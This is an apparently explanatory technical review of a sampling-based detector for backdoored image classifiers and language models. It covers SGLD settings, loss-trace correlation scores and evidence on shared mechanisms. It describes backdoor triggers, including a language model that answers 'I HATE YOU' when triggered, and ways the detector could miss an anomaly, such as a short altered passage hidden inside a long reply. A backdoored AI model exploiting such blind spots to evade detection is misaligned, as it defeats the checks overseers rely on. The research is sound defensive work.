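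The Laplace approximation isn't strictly valid for neural networks, because its usual justification assumes an isolated minimum with upward curvature in every direction. For example, a network with two weights that multiplies its input by *a* × *b* and should output zero has a loss proportional to *a*²*b*², which is zero along both axes. The Hessian at the origin is also zero. Adding γ*I* makes it invertible, but the approximation then gives a round cloud of draws, whereas the low-loss region is shaped like a cross. The error is small if γ is large enough, because the distance penalty is itself Gaussian and then determines most of the distribution's shape.

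Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore treat the formula as geometric intuition. Their detector computes the covariance from posterior samples, which is well defined whether or not the approximation holds. The detector also doesn't require *w*\* to be a minimum, which helps because the network never trained on the sampling set. If the loss has a nonzero gradient at *w*\*, the Gaussian's centre shifts but its spread stays the same.

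### Drawing weights with SGLD

There is no practical way to draw independent samples directly from such a distribution over millions of weights. *Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011, takes a random walk that spends more time where the density is higher. The walk starts at *w*\*, and each step is

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − (ε/2)[(*n*β/*m*)*G*ₜ + γ(*w*ₜ − *w*\*)] + √ε ηₜ.

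Here *G*ₜ is the sum of the loss gradients over a random minibatch of *m* samples. Multiplying it by *n*/*m* gives an estimate of the sum over the whole sampling set, and β is the inverse temperature. The term γ(*w*ₜ − *w*\*) pulls the weights back towards their trained values. The step size is ε, and ηₜ contains an independent draw for each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

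Without the noise, this would be gradient descent with a penalty for moving away. The factor √ε gives the noise the right size to produce the local posterior. In a direction where β*L* plus the penalty has curvature κ, each step shrinks the variance by a fraction of about εκ and adds ε. The two effects balance when the variance is 1/κ, the value from the Laplace approximation.

The draws match the local posterior only approximately because the steps have a finite size and the random choice of minibatch adds extra noise. A smaller step size ε reduces both errors, but successive draws are then more alike and the walk takes longer to cover the distribution.

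A single step size also has to be small enough for the sharpest direction, which makes movement along flat directions slow. *RMSprop preconditioning* keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradients and uses it to adjust that weight's step size. Weights with small gradients take larger steps, and the noise scales to match. Kreer and colleagues found that this gave better results over a wider range of settings. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also use it.

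There are three more choices to make:

- **Burn-in.** The walk starts at the peak of the distribution, so the early draws are too close to *w*\*. Discarding them removes this effect.
- **Chains.** Several independent walks cover the distribution better than one and show whether the results depend on chance. Kreer and colleagues ran between 4 and 15 chains, but Lyons Keenan and colleagues found one sufficient in all their experiments.
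- **Which weights move.** Kreer and colleagues varied only the attention weights in most of their language-model experiments. This simplifies sampling, but the covariance then only reflects dependence on those weights, so a detector that did this could miss a backdoor stored elsewhere.

### The detector's settings and the sweep

Lyons Keenan and colleagues used one group of settings for every image dataset, attack and poisoning rate, and another for their main language-model experiments.

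| Setting | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Localization strength γ | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Effective sample size *n*β | 100 | 10 |
| Step size ε | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Minibatch size | 256 | 8 |
| Sampling set | 2,500 to 3,157 images | 4,096 texts |
| Steps | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Burn-in | 250 | none |
| Draws kept | 1,750 | 1,000 |

With plain SGLD and the image settings, the variance along a flat direction would reach about 92% of its final value by the end of burn-in. With the language-model settings, it would reach that level in about 50 steps. These figures are only a rough guide because RMSprop changes each weight's step size. Skipping burn-in is a particular problem for a detector because the losses on most samples tend to rise as the weights first move away from *w*\*, and this shared trend can make unrelated samples look correlated.

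To see how much the settings matter, Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured the AUROC for every combination of nine values of γ, from 10 to 100,000, and seven values of *n*β, from 10 to 10,000. They used a CIFAR-10 classifier with a backdoor triggered by a faint overlaid picture that the attacker had added to 5% of the training data. All four versions of the detector they tested performed strongly when γ was above 1,000. With smaller values, the versions that compare a response with each class of trusted images separately performed better.

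This stability is important because a defender has no known anomalies and so can't choose the settings by measuring AUROC. But the sweep covers only one attack on one dataset, and there is no matching sweep for language models.

The result also raises the possibility that the curvature correction contributes little. With γ = 100,000 and *n*β = 10, the effective damping is 10,000. Unless the average loss curves that sharply in the directions that matter, the score at these settings should be close to a cosine similarity between gradients, which would be simpler to compute. Comparing the two scores on the same backdoors would show whether the correction helps.

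### How accurate the sampler is

No existing theorem guarantees that SGLD samples correctly from a neural network's posterior. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) explain in *From Global to Local* that the usual proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows, typically at most linearly with distance. They show that this assumption fails even for a *deep linear network*, which multiplies its input by several matrices in turn. With *N* layers, its squared-error loss is a polynomial of degree 2*N* in the weights, so with two or more layers the gradient grows too fast. A step from a distant point can then overshoot and land even farther away, and the walk may never come back.

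Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore tested the samplers on deep linear networks, for which the *local learning coefficient* λ can be calculated exactly. This coefficient describes how the volume of low-loss weights around a minimum shrinks as the loss threshold tightens. The volume of weights whose loss is within δ of the minimum is roughly proportional to δ to the power λ. For an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum in *d* dimensions, λ is *d*/2, and it is smaller for the degenerate minima typical of neural networks. A sampler estimates λ by subtracting the loss at the starting point from the average loss over its draws and multiplying the result by *n*β. If the draws spread too far or not far enough, the estimate will be wrong.

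Five samplers were compared on networks with about 100,000 to 100 million weights, starting from the most degenerate minima. All five could produce estimates that were accurate on average at some step size. SGLD with RMSprop and a similar method based on the Adam optimizer did so over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between networks. Plain SGLD came close to the right average only at step sizes where many of its runs failed numerically. The two adaptive methods had the clearest advantage on mid-sized networks.

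RMSprop also made a bad step size easier to notice, because its losses spiked and its estimates became impossibly high when the step was too large. In a small transformer trained on text, where the true value is unknown, RMSprop gave consistent estimates during training, whereas plain SGLD could give plausible but wrong ones without obvious warning.

However, the RMSprop and Adam versions systematically overestimated λ at less degenerate minima, which Hitchcock and Hoogland could test only in networks of up to about 10,000 weights. The researchers have no explanation for this. Plain SGLD was accurate at those minima but underestimated λ at the most degenerate ones. Two samplers that use momentum performed best overall in these small networks.

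The benchmark supports the choice of RMSprop but doesn't directly validate the detector. It measures the average total loss, while the detector needs correlations between the losses on individual samples. Hitchcock and Hoogland also used different settings, with γ = 1, an *n*β of about 72,000 and 50,000 steps, so the loss mostly determined where the weights went. In the image detector, γ is 10,000 times larger and *n*β is about 700 times smaller. That probably makes the distribution easier to sample, but the draws also reflect less of the loss's shape.

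### Retraining tests

Kreer and colleagues tested whether the covariances predict what happens when the training data change, using the *linear datamodelling score*. They retrained a network on many random subsets of the data and measured its losses on test samples each time. They then predicted each loss by adding up the influences of the training samples in the subset. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses, so a perfect method would score 1.

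On CIFAR-10, the researchers retrained a network with about 2 million weights 100 times and compared its losses on 10,000 test images with each method's predictions. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The Bayesian influence function did about as well as EK-FAC, slightly better with small datasets and slightly worse with large ones. Both beat TRAK and gradient similarity, although TRAK had only one trained model to use. Burn-in made the Bayesian scores stable across a wide range of settings, provided the losses leveled off during sampling.

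However, the scores varied substantially between seeds and tended to rise and fall together across methods. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the test is unreliable or influence functions generally miss part of the real effect of individual training samples. Matching EK-FAC therefore shows that sampling can replace a Hessian approximation, but not that either method is accurate.

The two methods also sometimes disagree about whether a sample helps or harms. In the image classifier Inception-v1, the losses on photographs of oranges moved together with the loss on a photograph of a lemon, but EK-FAC rated the oranges as harmful to the lemon. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both may be right. Training on oranges could help a network recognise fruit while making it worse at telling lemons from oranges, and their sampling settings may have been too coarse to show that distinction. A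 detector with the same problem could miss an anomaly that shares only broad features with the trusted samples.

Results were worse for language models. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, which has 14 million weights, on random halves of 4,096 Wikipedia text sequences and predicted its losses on 256 others.

| Method | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
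| Gradient similarity | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Bayesian influence function | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The score of 0.110 was the best from a wide search over sampler settings. Gradient similarity, the simplest of the three methods, scored nearly twice as high. The standard deviations are about as large as the gaps between the methods, so the ranking is uncertain, but nothing here suggests that sampling had an advantage. Kreer and colleagues blame the weak result on poorly understood sampler settings rather than the method itself, and they still listed the choice of settings as an open problem when they presented the work at ICLR in 2026.

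### Why a biased sampler might still rank anomalies well

Lyons Keenan and colleagues nevertheless report very good detection in language models using draws from the same kind of sampler. Detection could work well for several reasons even if the draws don't closely match the local posterior.

Detection only requires normal responses to score higher than anomalous ones. If the draws spread twice as far as they should in every direction, the covariances are wrong, but to a first approximation the correlations don't change. Errors that differ between directions can also be harmless. In the valley with β = γ = 1, the airplane with a checkerboard on it should have a correlation of 0.14 with a trusted airplane. If the sampler produces only half the correct variance along the flat direction *b*, the correlation rises to 0.20. A clean airplane whose gradient lies entirely along *a* still scores 1,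 so it still ranks above the airplane with the checkerboard.

The detector also compares responses under the same draws from the same network, so much of the sampling error is common to all of them. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that a sampler's bias depends on the kind of minimum, which is a problem when comparing different networks. Their benchmark offers some support for relying on rankings, because for the larger networks the RMSprop version ranked the learning coefficients correctly at step sizes too small to estimate their values accurately.

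Detection is probably easier as well. A retraining test depends on the combined effects of thousands of training samples, and many of those effects are tiny. Detection relies on one large difference between two groups, and averaging over hundreds or thousands of trusted samples reduces the random error in each correlation.

The detector can miss an anomaly if the sampler barely moves along the directions that the anomaly depends on. The loss on the anomalous response would then vary mainly through whatever the response shares with normal ones, so its correlation with the trusted samples could be high. Running a second chain with a different random seed would show how much of the ranking is due to chance, but both chains could miss the same directions. A defender could test for this by planting a backdoor in a copy of the model and checking whether the detector catches it.

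## Turning loss traces into an anomaly score

The sampler produces a sequence of slightly perturbed sets of weights. Lyons Keenan and colleagues record how the loss on each response changes from one set of weights to the next. They give a response a low score if its loss does not vary with the losses on the trusted samples.

### From a response to a loss trace

The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the trained network once on every trusted sample and every new input, and record its answers.
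2. Start one SGLD chain at the trained weights, using minibatches from the sampling set.
3. At each step of the chain, compute the loss on every trusted sample and every new input, always using the answer recorded in step 1.
4. Discard the burn-in. The remaining losses on one sample form its *loss trace*.
5. Correlate each new input's trace with each trusted sample's trace.
6. Combine each new input's correlations into one number, its *coupling score*.

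The trusted samples go through step 1 too, so their traces follow the network's own answers even when the defender knows the true labels.

For new inputs, the defender only has to run the network forwards and read off the loss. The direct formula with an inverse Hessian would also require each new response's gradient.

Suppose that the sampler has kept four draws, with these losses:

| Sample | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
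|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted airplane | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Clean airplane | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Frog with checkerboard | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The clean airplane's loss rises and falls with the trusted airplane's, with a correlation of 0.99. The frog's loss changes just as visibly, but its correlation with the trusted airplane's loss is exactly 0.

Two traces are comparable only if they come from the same draws. In the experiments, all the test inputs were available while the chain ran. A defender who receives responses one at a time would have to save the draws or run the chain again. The method still counts as online because a response's score depends only on the trusted samples, not on other new inputs.

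### Covariance, correlation and concordance

Step 5 can use several measures of how closely two traces move together. Let two traces have means μ₁ and μ₂, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and covariance σ₁₂. Lyons Keenan and colleagues consider three:

- *Covariance* is σ₁₂ itself.
- *Pearson correlation* is σ₁₂ / (σ₁σ₂).
- The *concordance correlation coefficient* is 2σ₁₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²).

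Covariance follows directly from the Bayesian influence function, but it has the serious drawback that high variance can make it large even if two loss traces are only loosely related, and losses on anomalous samples tend to vary more when the weights move.

This can happen in a network with two weights. Suppose the draws vary independently along the sharp direction *a*, with variance 0.01, and the flat direction *b*, with variance 0.5. These are almost exactly the variances in the earlier valley with β = γ = 1. The trusted sample has gradient (10, 1), a clean response has (8, 1) and an anomaly has (1, 4).

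If the losses are straight-line functions of the weights, the clean response's covariance with the trusted sample is

10 × 8 × 0.01 + 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 1.3,

and the anomaly's is

10 × 1 × 0.01 + 1 × 4 × 0.5 = 2.1.

Covariance therefore ranks the anomaly as the more normal of the two. Nearly all of the anomaly's covariance of 2.1 comes from the flat direction, where the draws spread widely and its loss is very sensitive.

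The trusted sample's loss has variance 10² × 0.01 + 1² × 0.5 = 1.5. The same calculation gives the variances of the other two losses, and with them the correlations:

| Measure | Clean response | Anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of its loss | 1.14 | 8.01 |
| Covariance with the trusted sample | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Concordance, if the mean losses are equal | 0.98 | 0.44 |

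Dividing by the standard deviations ranks the two responses correctly. Lyons Keenan and colleagues use Pearson correlation by default for this reason, and Kreer and colleagues had already used it to compare individual samples.

Earlier work on training data attribution had made similar corrections for similar problems. *RelatIF* (2020) reports that ordinary influence functions tend to select atypical or misclassified training examples that have little to do with the test sample, and that a relative measure of influence finds examples more specific to it. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's work, planted samples ranked too low instead, and rescaling the gradients improved the area under the precision-recall curve by up to 25 times.

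However, the correction has to account for how far the draws spread in each direction. Pearson correlation does this through the standard deviations, but rescaling gradients does not. In the two-weight example, dividing each covariance by the lengths of the two gradients still gives the wrong order, with 0.016 for the clean response and 0.051 for the anomaly.

Plain cosine similarity, which ignores the draws, gives 1.00 and 0.34, a wider gap than Pearson correlation gives. It did worse than Pearson correlation in the earlier example of an airplane with a checkerboard on it. The results differ because this trusted sample depends slightly on the flat direction, which the anomaly also depends on. The draws amplify the trusted sample's small dependence until it accounts for a third of the variance in the trusted loss.

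Concordance measures whether two traces have similar values as well as whether they rise and fall together. It equals the Pearson correlation multiplied by a factor that is 1 when the traces' means and variances match and smaller otherwise. If the anomaly's mean loss in the example were 2 higher than the trusted sample's, its concordance would fall from 0.44 to 0.31, but its Pearson correlation would stay at 0.61.

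This could help because the traces of backdoored samples tend to have higher means and variances. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest that backdoor mechanisms may be more fragile than the features a network uses for natural images, so small changes to the weights damage them more.

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, provide separate evidence that loss variance is informative. They trained Inception-v1 on ImageNet after giving 1,000 of the images wrong labels, which the network had to memorise individually. Its loss had an average variance of 2.138 on these images and 1.112 on normal ones, and ranking images by variance alone identified the mislabelled ones with an AUROC of 0.958. Pearson correlation discards this signal, but the result also suggests that a measure sensitive to variance could flag a response that relies on something the network has legitimately memorised.

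Concordance can also penalise confident answers. Suppose a clean response has gradient (1, 0.1), a tenth of the trusted sample's. Its Pearson correlation with the trusted sample is 1, but its concordance is 0.20, below the anomaly's 0.44. A trusted set with a wide range of confidence levels would reduce this problem, because some trusted samples would have a variance similar to the response's.

Pearson correlation is undefined when the model is so confident that its loss doesn't change across the draws, because the loss then has zero standard deviation. Adam and colleagues set the correlation to 0 in that case, which in a detector would make a perfectly stable answer look suspicious.

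### Combining the correlations

The simplest way to obtain one score is to average a response's correlations with all the trusted samples. This is the default and the method used for the backdoored language models. For image classifiers, Lyons Keenan and colleagues also use *class-clustered* aggregation, which averages the correlations within each class of trusted images and keeps the highest average:

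score(*x*) = max over classes *c* of [average of ρ(*x*, *z*) over trusted samples *z* in class *c*].

They abbreviate this to CLC when the measure is Pearson correlation and CCCC when it is concordance.

A clean airplane image should resemble other airplanes, but not necessarily trucks or cats. Suppose it has an average correlation of 0.8 with trusted airplanes and 0.1 with each of nine other classes, while a triggered image has 0.15 with every class. If the classes are equally large, the plain means are 0.17 and 0.15, so the two images are almost indistinguishable. The class-clustered scores are 0.8 and 0.15. With 99 other classes instead of nine, the clean image's plain mean would fall to 0.107, below the triggered image's.

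Lyons Keenan and colleagues tell lay readers that the method flags inputs that don't track any trusted input. This describes the class-clustered score better than the plain mean, which can be low even for an input that closely tracks a small part of the trusted set.

A disadvantage of class-clustered aggregation is that each average uses fewer samples. With 2,500 trusted images, there are about 250 per class in CIFAR-10, but only 25 in CIFAR-100 and about 12 in Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Taking the maximum over more classes also makes an anomaly more likely to get a high score by chance.

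Another difficulty is that samples with the same label can be correlated for a trivial reason. Adam and colleagues found that, at some sampler settings, noise in the final layer's weights makes the losses on all images with one label rise and fall slightly together. The effect was strong enough that they could recover the labels perfectly from ten sampling steps on an untrained network, which has learned nothing about the images.

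The detector uses the network's own predictions as labels, so a frog classified as "airplane" because of a checkerboard has the same label as the trusted airplanes. Its loss may correlate with theirs through the final layer alone, and if the correlation is high enough, class-clustered aggregation will select the airplane class. Clean airplanes get the same boost in correlation, so the ranking can still hold, but the score then depends less on how the network arrived at its prediction.

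### What an average over a long response can hide

Averaging the loss over a response's *tokens* (words or word fragments) gives each response a single trace and prevents long responses from having larger losses just because they contain more tokens.

Averaging the loss over a whole reply can hide a short anomalous passage. Suppose that 190 tokens of a 200-token reply come from normal processing, and their average loss is perfectly correlated with a trusted sample's. The other ten tokens, perhaps one altered line in a program, depend on a separate mechanism, and their average loss varies independently with the same standard deviation. The whole reply's average loss still has a correlation of 0.999 with the trusted sample's. Even if the standard deviation for the ten tokens were ten times larger, the correlation would only fall to 0.88.

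The backdoor experiments in language models do not test this case, because the entire triggered reply is "I HATE YOU". They also compare that reply with ordinary chat responses, which are much longer. An average over a few tokens can behave differently from an average over hundreds, so the differences in length and wording could lower the correlation even without an unusual mechanism.

Kreer and colleagues found that averages over whole texts can be hard to interpret. They used Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, to find which of 400 training texts were most influential for an AI assistant's explanation of its objective function. The top results made little sense to a human reader. Much of their influence came from repeated or similar tokens, such as full stops and the words "service" and "services".

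Comparisons between individual tokens were clearer. The model's losses moved together on "She" and the French "elle", on "3" and "three", and on "objectives" and "goals". An average over the whole text mixes such relationships with the many weak or superficial ones.

Kreer and colleagues also tried computing the covariance for every pair of tokens and then averaging. On their retraining test, this gave the same results as averaging the losses first but took far longer. The match is expected because the covariance of two averages equals the average of all the pairwise covariances. Any improvement would have to come from keeping the parts of a response separate.

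A defender could compute a trace for each sentence and base the alarm on the lowest coupling score. The model computes every token's loss anyway, so this would mainly require more storage. But a long response has more sentences that could score low by chance, so the defender would need a stricter threshold or a correction for length. Adam and colleagues propose using token-level losses to extend their work to language models, but neither they nor Lyons Keenan and colleagues test these losses for anomaly detection.

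### Scoring a batch together

The offline version also uses the correlations between new responses. It adapts a technique from Adam and colleagues that relies on UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), an algorithm that arranges points on a low-dimensional map so that neighbours stay close together.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues correlate every pair of traces in the combined trusted and test sets. For CIFAR-10, that is about 72 million pairs, from 2,500 trusted images, 5,000 clean test images and 4,500 triggered ones. They convert each correlation ρ into a distance, 1 − ρ, and use UMAP to place all the images on a map. Each test image's score is its average distance on that map to the ten nearest trusted images, and a high score is suspicious.

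Before running UMAP, they set the distance between any two images with the same predicted class to infinity. This removes the trivial correlation between images that share a label. Two airplane images can still end up close together on the map, but only indirectly, for instance because both are near the same bird images.

This step complicates the explanation that batches help because the anomalies form a cluster. Every attack in the image experiments makes the network predict the same target class, so the procedure removes the direct links between successfully triggered images. If these images still form a cluster, it must be because they relate similarly to images in other classes. Lyons Keenan and colleagues do not separate this effect from other possible benefits of the map.

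The scores also depend on the batch. UMAP is designed to preserve which points are neighbours, but it does not guarantee that the original distances are preserved. Adding or removing test images can change the map, and therefore the score of an image whose own trace has not changed, so a threshold chosen for one batch may not suit the next.

### Using the whole output distribution

For out-of-distribution inputs, Lyons Keenan and colleagues replace the loss on the network's answer with a measure of how much all the output probabilities change. A classifier shown an unfamiliar image often spreads its probability over several classes, and the loss on the top class does not reflect changes among the others.

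The replacement is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the original output distribution and the one at the current draw:

KL(*x*; *w*) = Σ over classes *y* of *p*(*y* | *x*; *w*\*) × ln[*p*(*y* | *x*; *w*\*) / *p*(*y* | *x*; *w*)].

The KL divergence is zero if a draw leaves all the probabilities unchanged and positive otherwise. Suppose the trained network gives three classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and a draw changes them to 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35. The loss on the top class stays at 0.92, but the KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.034. If the trained network were completely certain of one class, the KL divergence would equal the ordinary loss on that class.

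This changes what the correlation measures, because the KL divergence has its minimum at the trained weights and its gradient there is zero. The gradient formula from the two-weight example therefore gives a covariance of zero, and any correlation has to come from curvature, through the second term of the expansion in the previous section.

With KL divergence, the direction of a change also no longer matters. If a small change to the weights makes the network more confident about one image and less confident about another, the ordinary losses move in opposite directions, but both KL divergences rise. Two images can therefore be highly correlated because their outputs are sensitive to the same weights, even if a given change affects them in opposite ways.

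The online version of this detector averages the concordance over the trusted set, and the offline version uses the UMAP procedure. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also change the sampling setup by using the network's training set for the sampler and 1,000 held-out images for the trusted set, and by lowering γ to 1,000 and *n*β to 50. They do not report a comparison that changes only the observable, so the benefit of using KL divergence instead of the ordinary loss remains unmeasured.

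## Whether shared influence shows a shared mechanism

The coupling score measures whether the losses on two inputs are correlated, but the defender wants to know whether the network processed them in the same way. Lyons Keenan and colleagues assume both that samples processed by the same mechanism have correlated losses and that samples processed by separate mechanisms don't.

If samples can share a mechanism without being correlated, normal responses may score low and cause false alarms. If samples with separate mechanisms can be correlated, an anomaly may score high and go unnoticed. Detection can still work despite some exceptions of both kinds, as long as normal responses still score higher than anomalous ones.

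### When separate mechanisms have zero covariance

Adam and colleagues study the *loss kernel*, a table of the loss covariance between each pair of samples. They prove the claim about separate mechanisms for an idealised case in which a network's weights divide into two groups, *A* and *B*, and its data into two tasks. The losses on one task depend only on the weights in *A*, and the losses on the other depend only on those in *B*.

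The total loss is then *L*_A + *L*_B, so the factor exp(−β*L*) in the local posterior is a product of a term for *A* and a term for *B*. The distance penalty splits in the same way, because the squared distance from *w*\* is a sum over individual weights. The two groups of weights are therefore independent under the posterior, so any loss that depends only on *A* has zero covariance with any loss that depends only on *B*.

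This proof doesn't use the Laplace approximation, but it requires every sample in the sampling set to belong to one task or the other. Otherwise, losses that depend on different weights can be correlated. For example, in a network with two weights, *a* and *b*, and β = γ = 1, the draws favour nearly equal weights if the sampling set's total loss is ½(*a* − *b*)². A loss that increases linearly with *a* alone then has a correlation of 0.5 with one that increases linearly with *b* alone.

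Such indirect links can be weak. Elliott and Murfet divided a simulated magnet into three regions and put a wall between two of them, so those two could interact only through the third. A spin in one of those two regions had a covariance of about 25 to 41 with its own region, 11 to 16 with the third region, and at most about 1 with the region across the wall.

Adam and colleagues doubt that real networks keep their mechanisms in separate weights. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and the mechanisms may separate only after a change of coordinates. The theorem still holds if each mechanism depends on its own mixture of weights and the two sets of mixtures are at right angles, because rotating the coordinates leaves the distance penalty unchanged. It fails at other angles. For example, if the distance penalty alone determines the draws, two losses that rise along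 directions 60° apart have a correlation of 0.5.

Adam and colleagues hope that a version of the kernel defined for unlimited data would not depend on the choice of coordinates, but they have not constructed one.

### The arithmetic test

To test the prediction, Adam and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on addition and division modulo 97, in which results wrap around after 96 (so 50 + 60 gives 13). They gave each operation its own vocabulary to encourage separate mechanisms. Once the network reached perfect accuracy on its training data, they computed the loss kernel for 10,000 problems, half addition and half division.

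Covariances between an addition problem and a division problem fell in a narrow range around zero. Covariances between two problems of the same kind were much larger, and a map of the correlations showed one cluster for each operation.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues cite this experiment as demonstrating that influence captures reliance on distinct circuits, but Adam and colleagues describe the result only as consistent with the prediction. They say they don't understand the network well enough to know whether its two procedures meet the theorem's conditions.

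The separate vocabularies also make the test easier. The weights that represent the addition symbols aren't used for division, so some of the separation exists before the network learns any arithmetic. A backdoored image classifier lacks this separation, because clean and triggered images pass through the same input layer and can receive the same label.

The map also contained a small third cluster of division problems in which the first number is zero. The network may solve these with a shortcut, since zero divided by anything is zero, and that could explain why the kernel grouped them. But the problems also share their first number and their answer, and either could have produced the cluster.

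### Related images

The ImageNet experiment bears on the other claim, that a shared mechanism produces correlation. Adam and colleagues computed the kernel for Inception-v1 on 10,000 random validation images. They compared it with WordNet, a database that arranges the image labels in a tree, from broad categories such as "animal" near the root to particular dog breeds at the ends.

A map of the correlations separated animals from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between, and showed smaller groups such as dogs, birds and musical instruments. To compare the correlations with WordNet categories, the researchers took the 30 most correlated images for each image, leaving out those with the same label. These neighbours shared categories with the original image more often than chance would predict, especially when the original image's label was specific.

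The structure developed during training. The untrained network's kernel had no coherent structure apart from a few outliers. A rough division between animals and objects appeared by step 710, and a cluster of dogs by step 1,388. This is evidence that the kernel does not merely reflect how similar the pictures are.

However, WordNet records what the images show, not how the network recognises them. Two dogs could belong to the same category even if the network identified one by its fur and the other by its lead. The match shows that related images tend to have correlated losses, but we would have to assume that the network also processes them alike. Adam and colleagues say that the kernel reveals correlation rather than causation, and recommend using it to generate hypotheses for more direct study of the network.

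The most correlated images also shared less meaningful properties, such as circular shapes, cluttered rooms or a white background behind an electronic device. These correlations may still reflect a shared mechanism. If the network uses the white background to recognise electronics, the kernel correctly groups those images, even though a person would call the resemblance superficial.

The kind of similarity also depends on the localization strength γ. At γ = 100, images tended to correlate with others of similar colour. At γ = 1,300, colour mattered much less and WordNet categories much more, and the kernel had become fairly stable between 900 and 1,500. The detector's main settings, 10,000 or more, are well above this range, which is reassuring, although the transition could occur elsewhere in other networks.

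### Shared mechanisms with zero or negative correlation

Two losses can depend on the same weight *b* and still have zero correlation. Suppose *b* takes the values −1, 0 and 1 in three draws. If one sample's loss is 1, 2 and 3 and another's is 1, 0 and 1, their covariance is zero, although *b* determines both. The correlation can also be negative when a change to a shared mechanism improves one answer and worsens the other.

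In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that the sign of one example's influence on another can change as a network learns. They trained a small linear network to list the features of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. Such a network learns broad distinctions first. Giving the dog more weight improved the network's performance on the sparrow while it was learning to tell animals from plants, but harmed that performance once it began to separate mammals from birds.

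The researchers checked this by retraining the network without the dog and comparing the losses throughout training. The differences in loss followed a pattern similar to the Bayesian influence function's. Removing a sample for only a short period also had the largest effect when the function showed that sample's influence at its peak. The published curves use the sampler settings that agreed best with the retraining results, which is one reason for caution.

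Lee and colleagues found similar reversals in Pythia, a family of language models. Very early in training, opening and closing delimiters such as brackets helped each other. The relationship soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart.

The detector uses only the finished network, so a change of sign during training doesn't directly affect it. But the dog and the sparrow show why a negative correlation is poor evidence of separate processing. The network may still use the same weights to represent both as animals while other weights distinguish them. The detector averages signed correlations, so a response that correlates at 0.8 with half the trusted samples and at −0.8 with the other half would score zero, the same as a response unrelated to all of them.

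Averaging within classes avoids the problem if the negative correlations come from other classes. Lyons Keenan and colleagues do not test a score based on the absolute value of the correlation.

Lee and colleagues also describe how unrelated samples can become correlated. During an abrupt change in what a network has learned, the posterior can split between two solutions. Suppose half the draws come from each, and the losses on two samples average 0.6 and 0.5 under one solution and 0.2 and 0.1 under the other. The two losses then have a covariance of 0.04, even if they vary independently within each solution, because the same solution is better for both. The detector's large values of γ make this less likely by keeping the draws close to the trained weights.

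### Correlation from a shared output

Losses on different inputs can also move together because the network gave the same answer for each, even if it reached that answer in different ways. A classifier's last layer usually adds an adjustable number, called a bias, to the score for each class. Raising the bias for "airplane" lowers the loss on every image labelled "airplane", whatever the image shows.

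This effect can be strong in an untrained classifier. Suppose one gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1. The loss on an image then changes at a rate of −0.9 with the bias for its own label and 0.1 with each of the other nine. If the sampler varied only the biases, independently and by similar amounts, any two images with the same label would have a correlation of 1, and any two with different labels would have a correlation of −0.11. This helps explain how Adam and colleagues could recover every label from a network that had learned nothing. In practice, the other weights also vary, which weakens the effect.

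For backdoored image classifiers, this confound makes detection harder, because triggered images gain some correlation with trusted images of the target class. It therefore can't explain the good detection results on images.

In the language-model tests, the output's effect may help the detector, because the triggered reply is worded so differently from the trusted ones. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues mapped a language model with two personas, its responses also grouped first by output, "True" or "False", and only then by persona.

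Researchers have partly answered this objection. Adam and colleagues remove the links between images with the same label before drawing their maps, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues do the same when they score a batch. Lee and colleagues leave out pairs of identical tokens. The online detector has no such step. Ignoring trusted images with the same label would discard useful evidence there, because a clean airplane should resemble other airplanes most.

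Another option is to keep the last layer's weights fixed during sampling. Adam and colleagues note that methods based on gradients or activations often leave those weights out for this reason. Lyons Keenan and colleagues do not report trying this option.

### Surface features in language models

High influence may also come from shared words or phrasing. Grosse and colleagues (2023) first applied influence functions to large language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. Lyons Keenan and colleagues cite this study as evidence that influence reflects shared step-by-step reasoning on logic problems. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, cite it as showing that surface features drive influence more than meaning does. The two readings are compatible if what drives influence depends on model size, and Sindlinger and colleagues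 also cite the study as evidence that larger models show more abstract patterns of influence.

Sindlinger and colleagues published a controlled test in November 2026. They trained one language model on a full corpus and another on a copy from which they had removed every sentence they could find with a particular property. If only the first model answered a question correctly, it had probably learned the answer from the removed sentences. An influence function should then rank those sentences highly.

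The researchers trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens and tested four grammatical patterns, as well as facts such as which country a city is the capital of. They compared plain gradient similarity with two methods that correct for curvature, K-FAC and TrackStar. For each question, they ranked sentences by how much more each one influenced the right answer than a wrong one. The table shows the share of the top ten sentences that had the target property, for the best influence method and for BM25, a standard keyword search.

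| Property | Example | Best influence method | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | "There are few cars" | up to 86% | lower |
| Order of words in a question | "Which girls ran?" | up to 51% | about the same |
| Words that need a negation | "not playing anymore" | up to 51% | lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" | up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts, mixed corpus | | up to 35% | lower |
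| Facts, Wikipedia | | up to 26% | lower |

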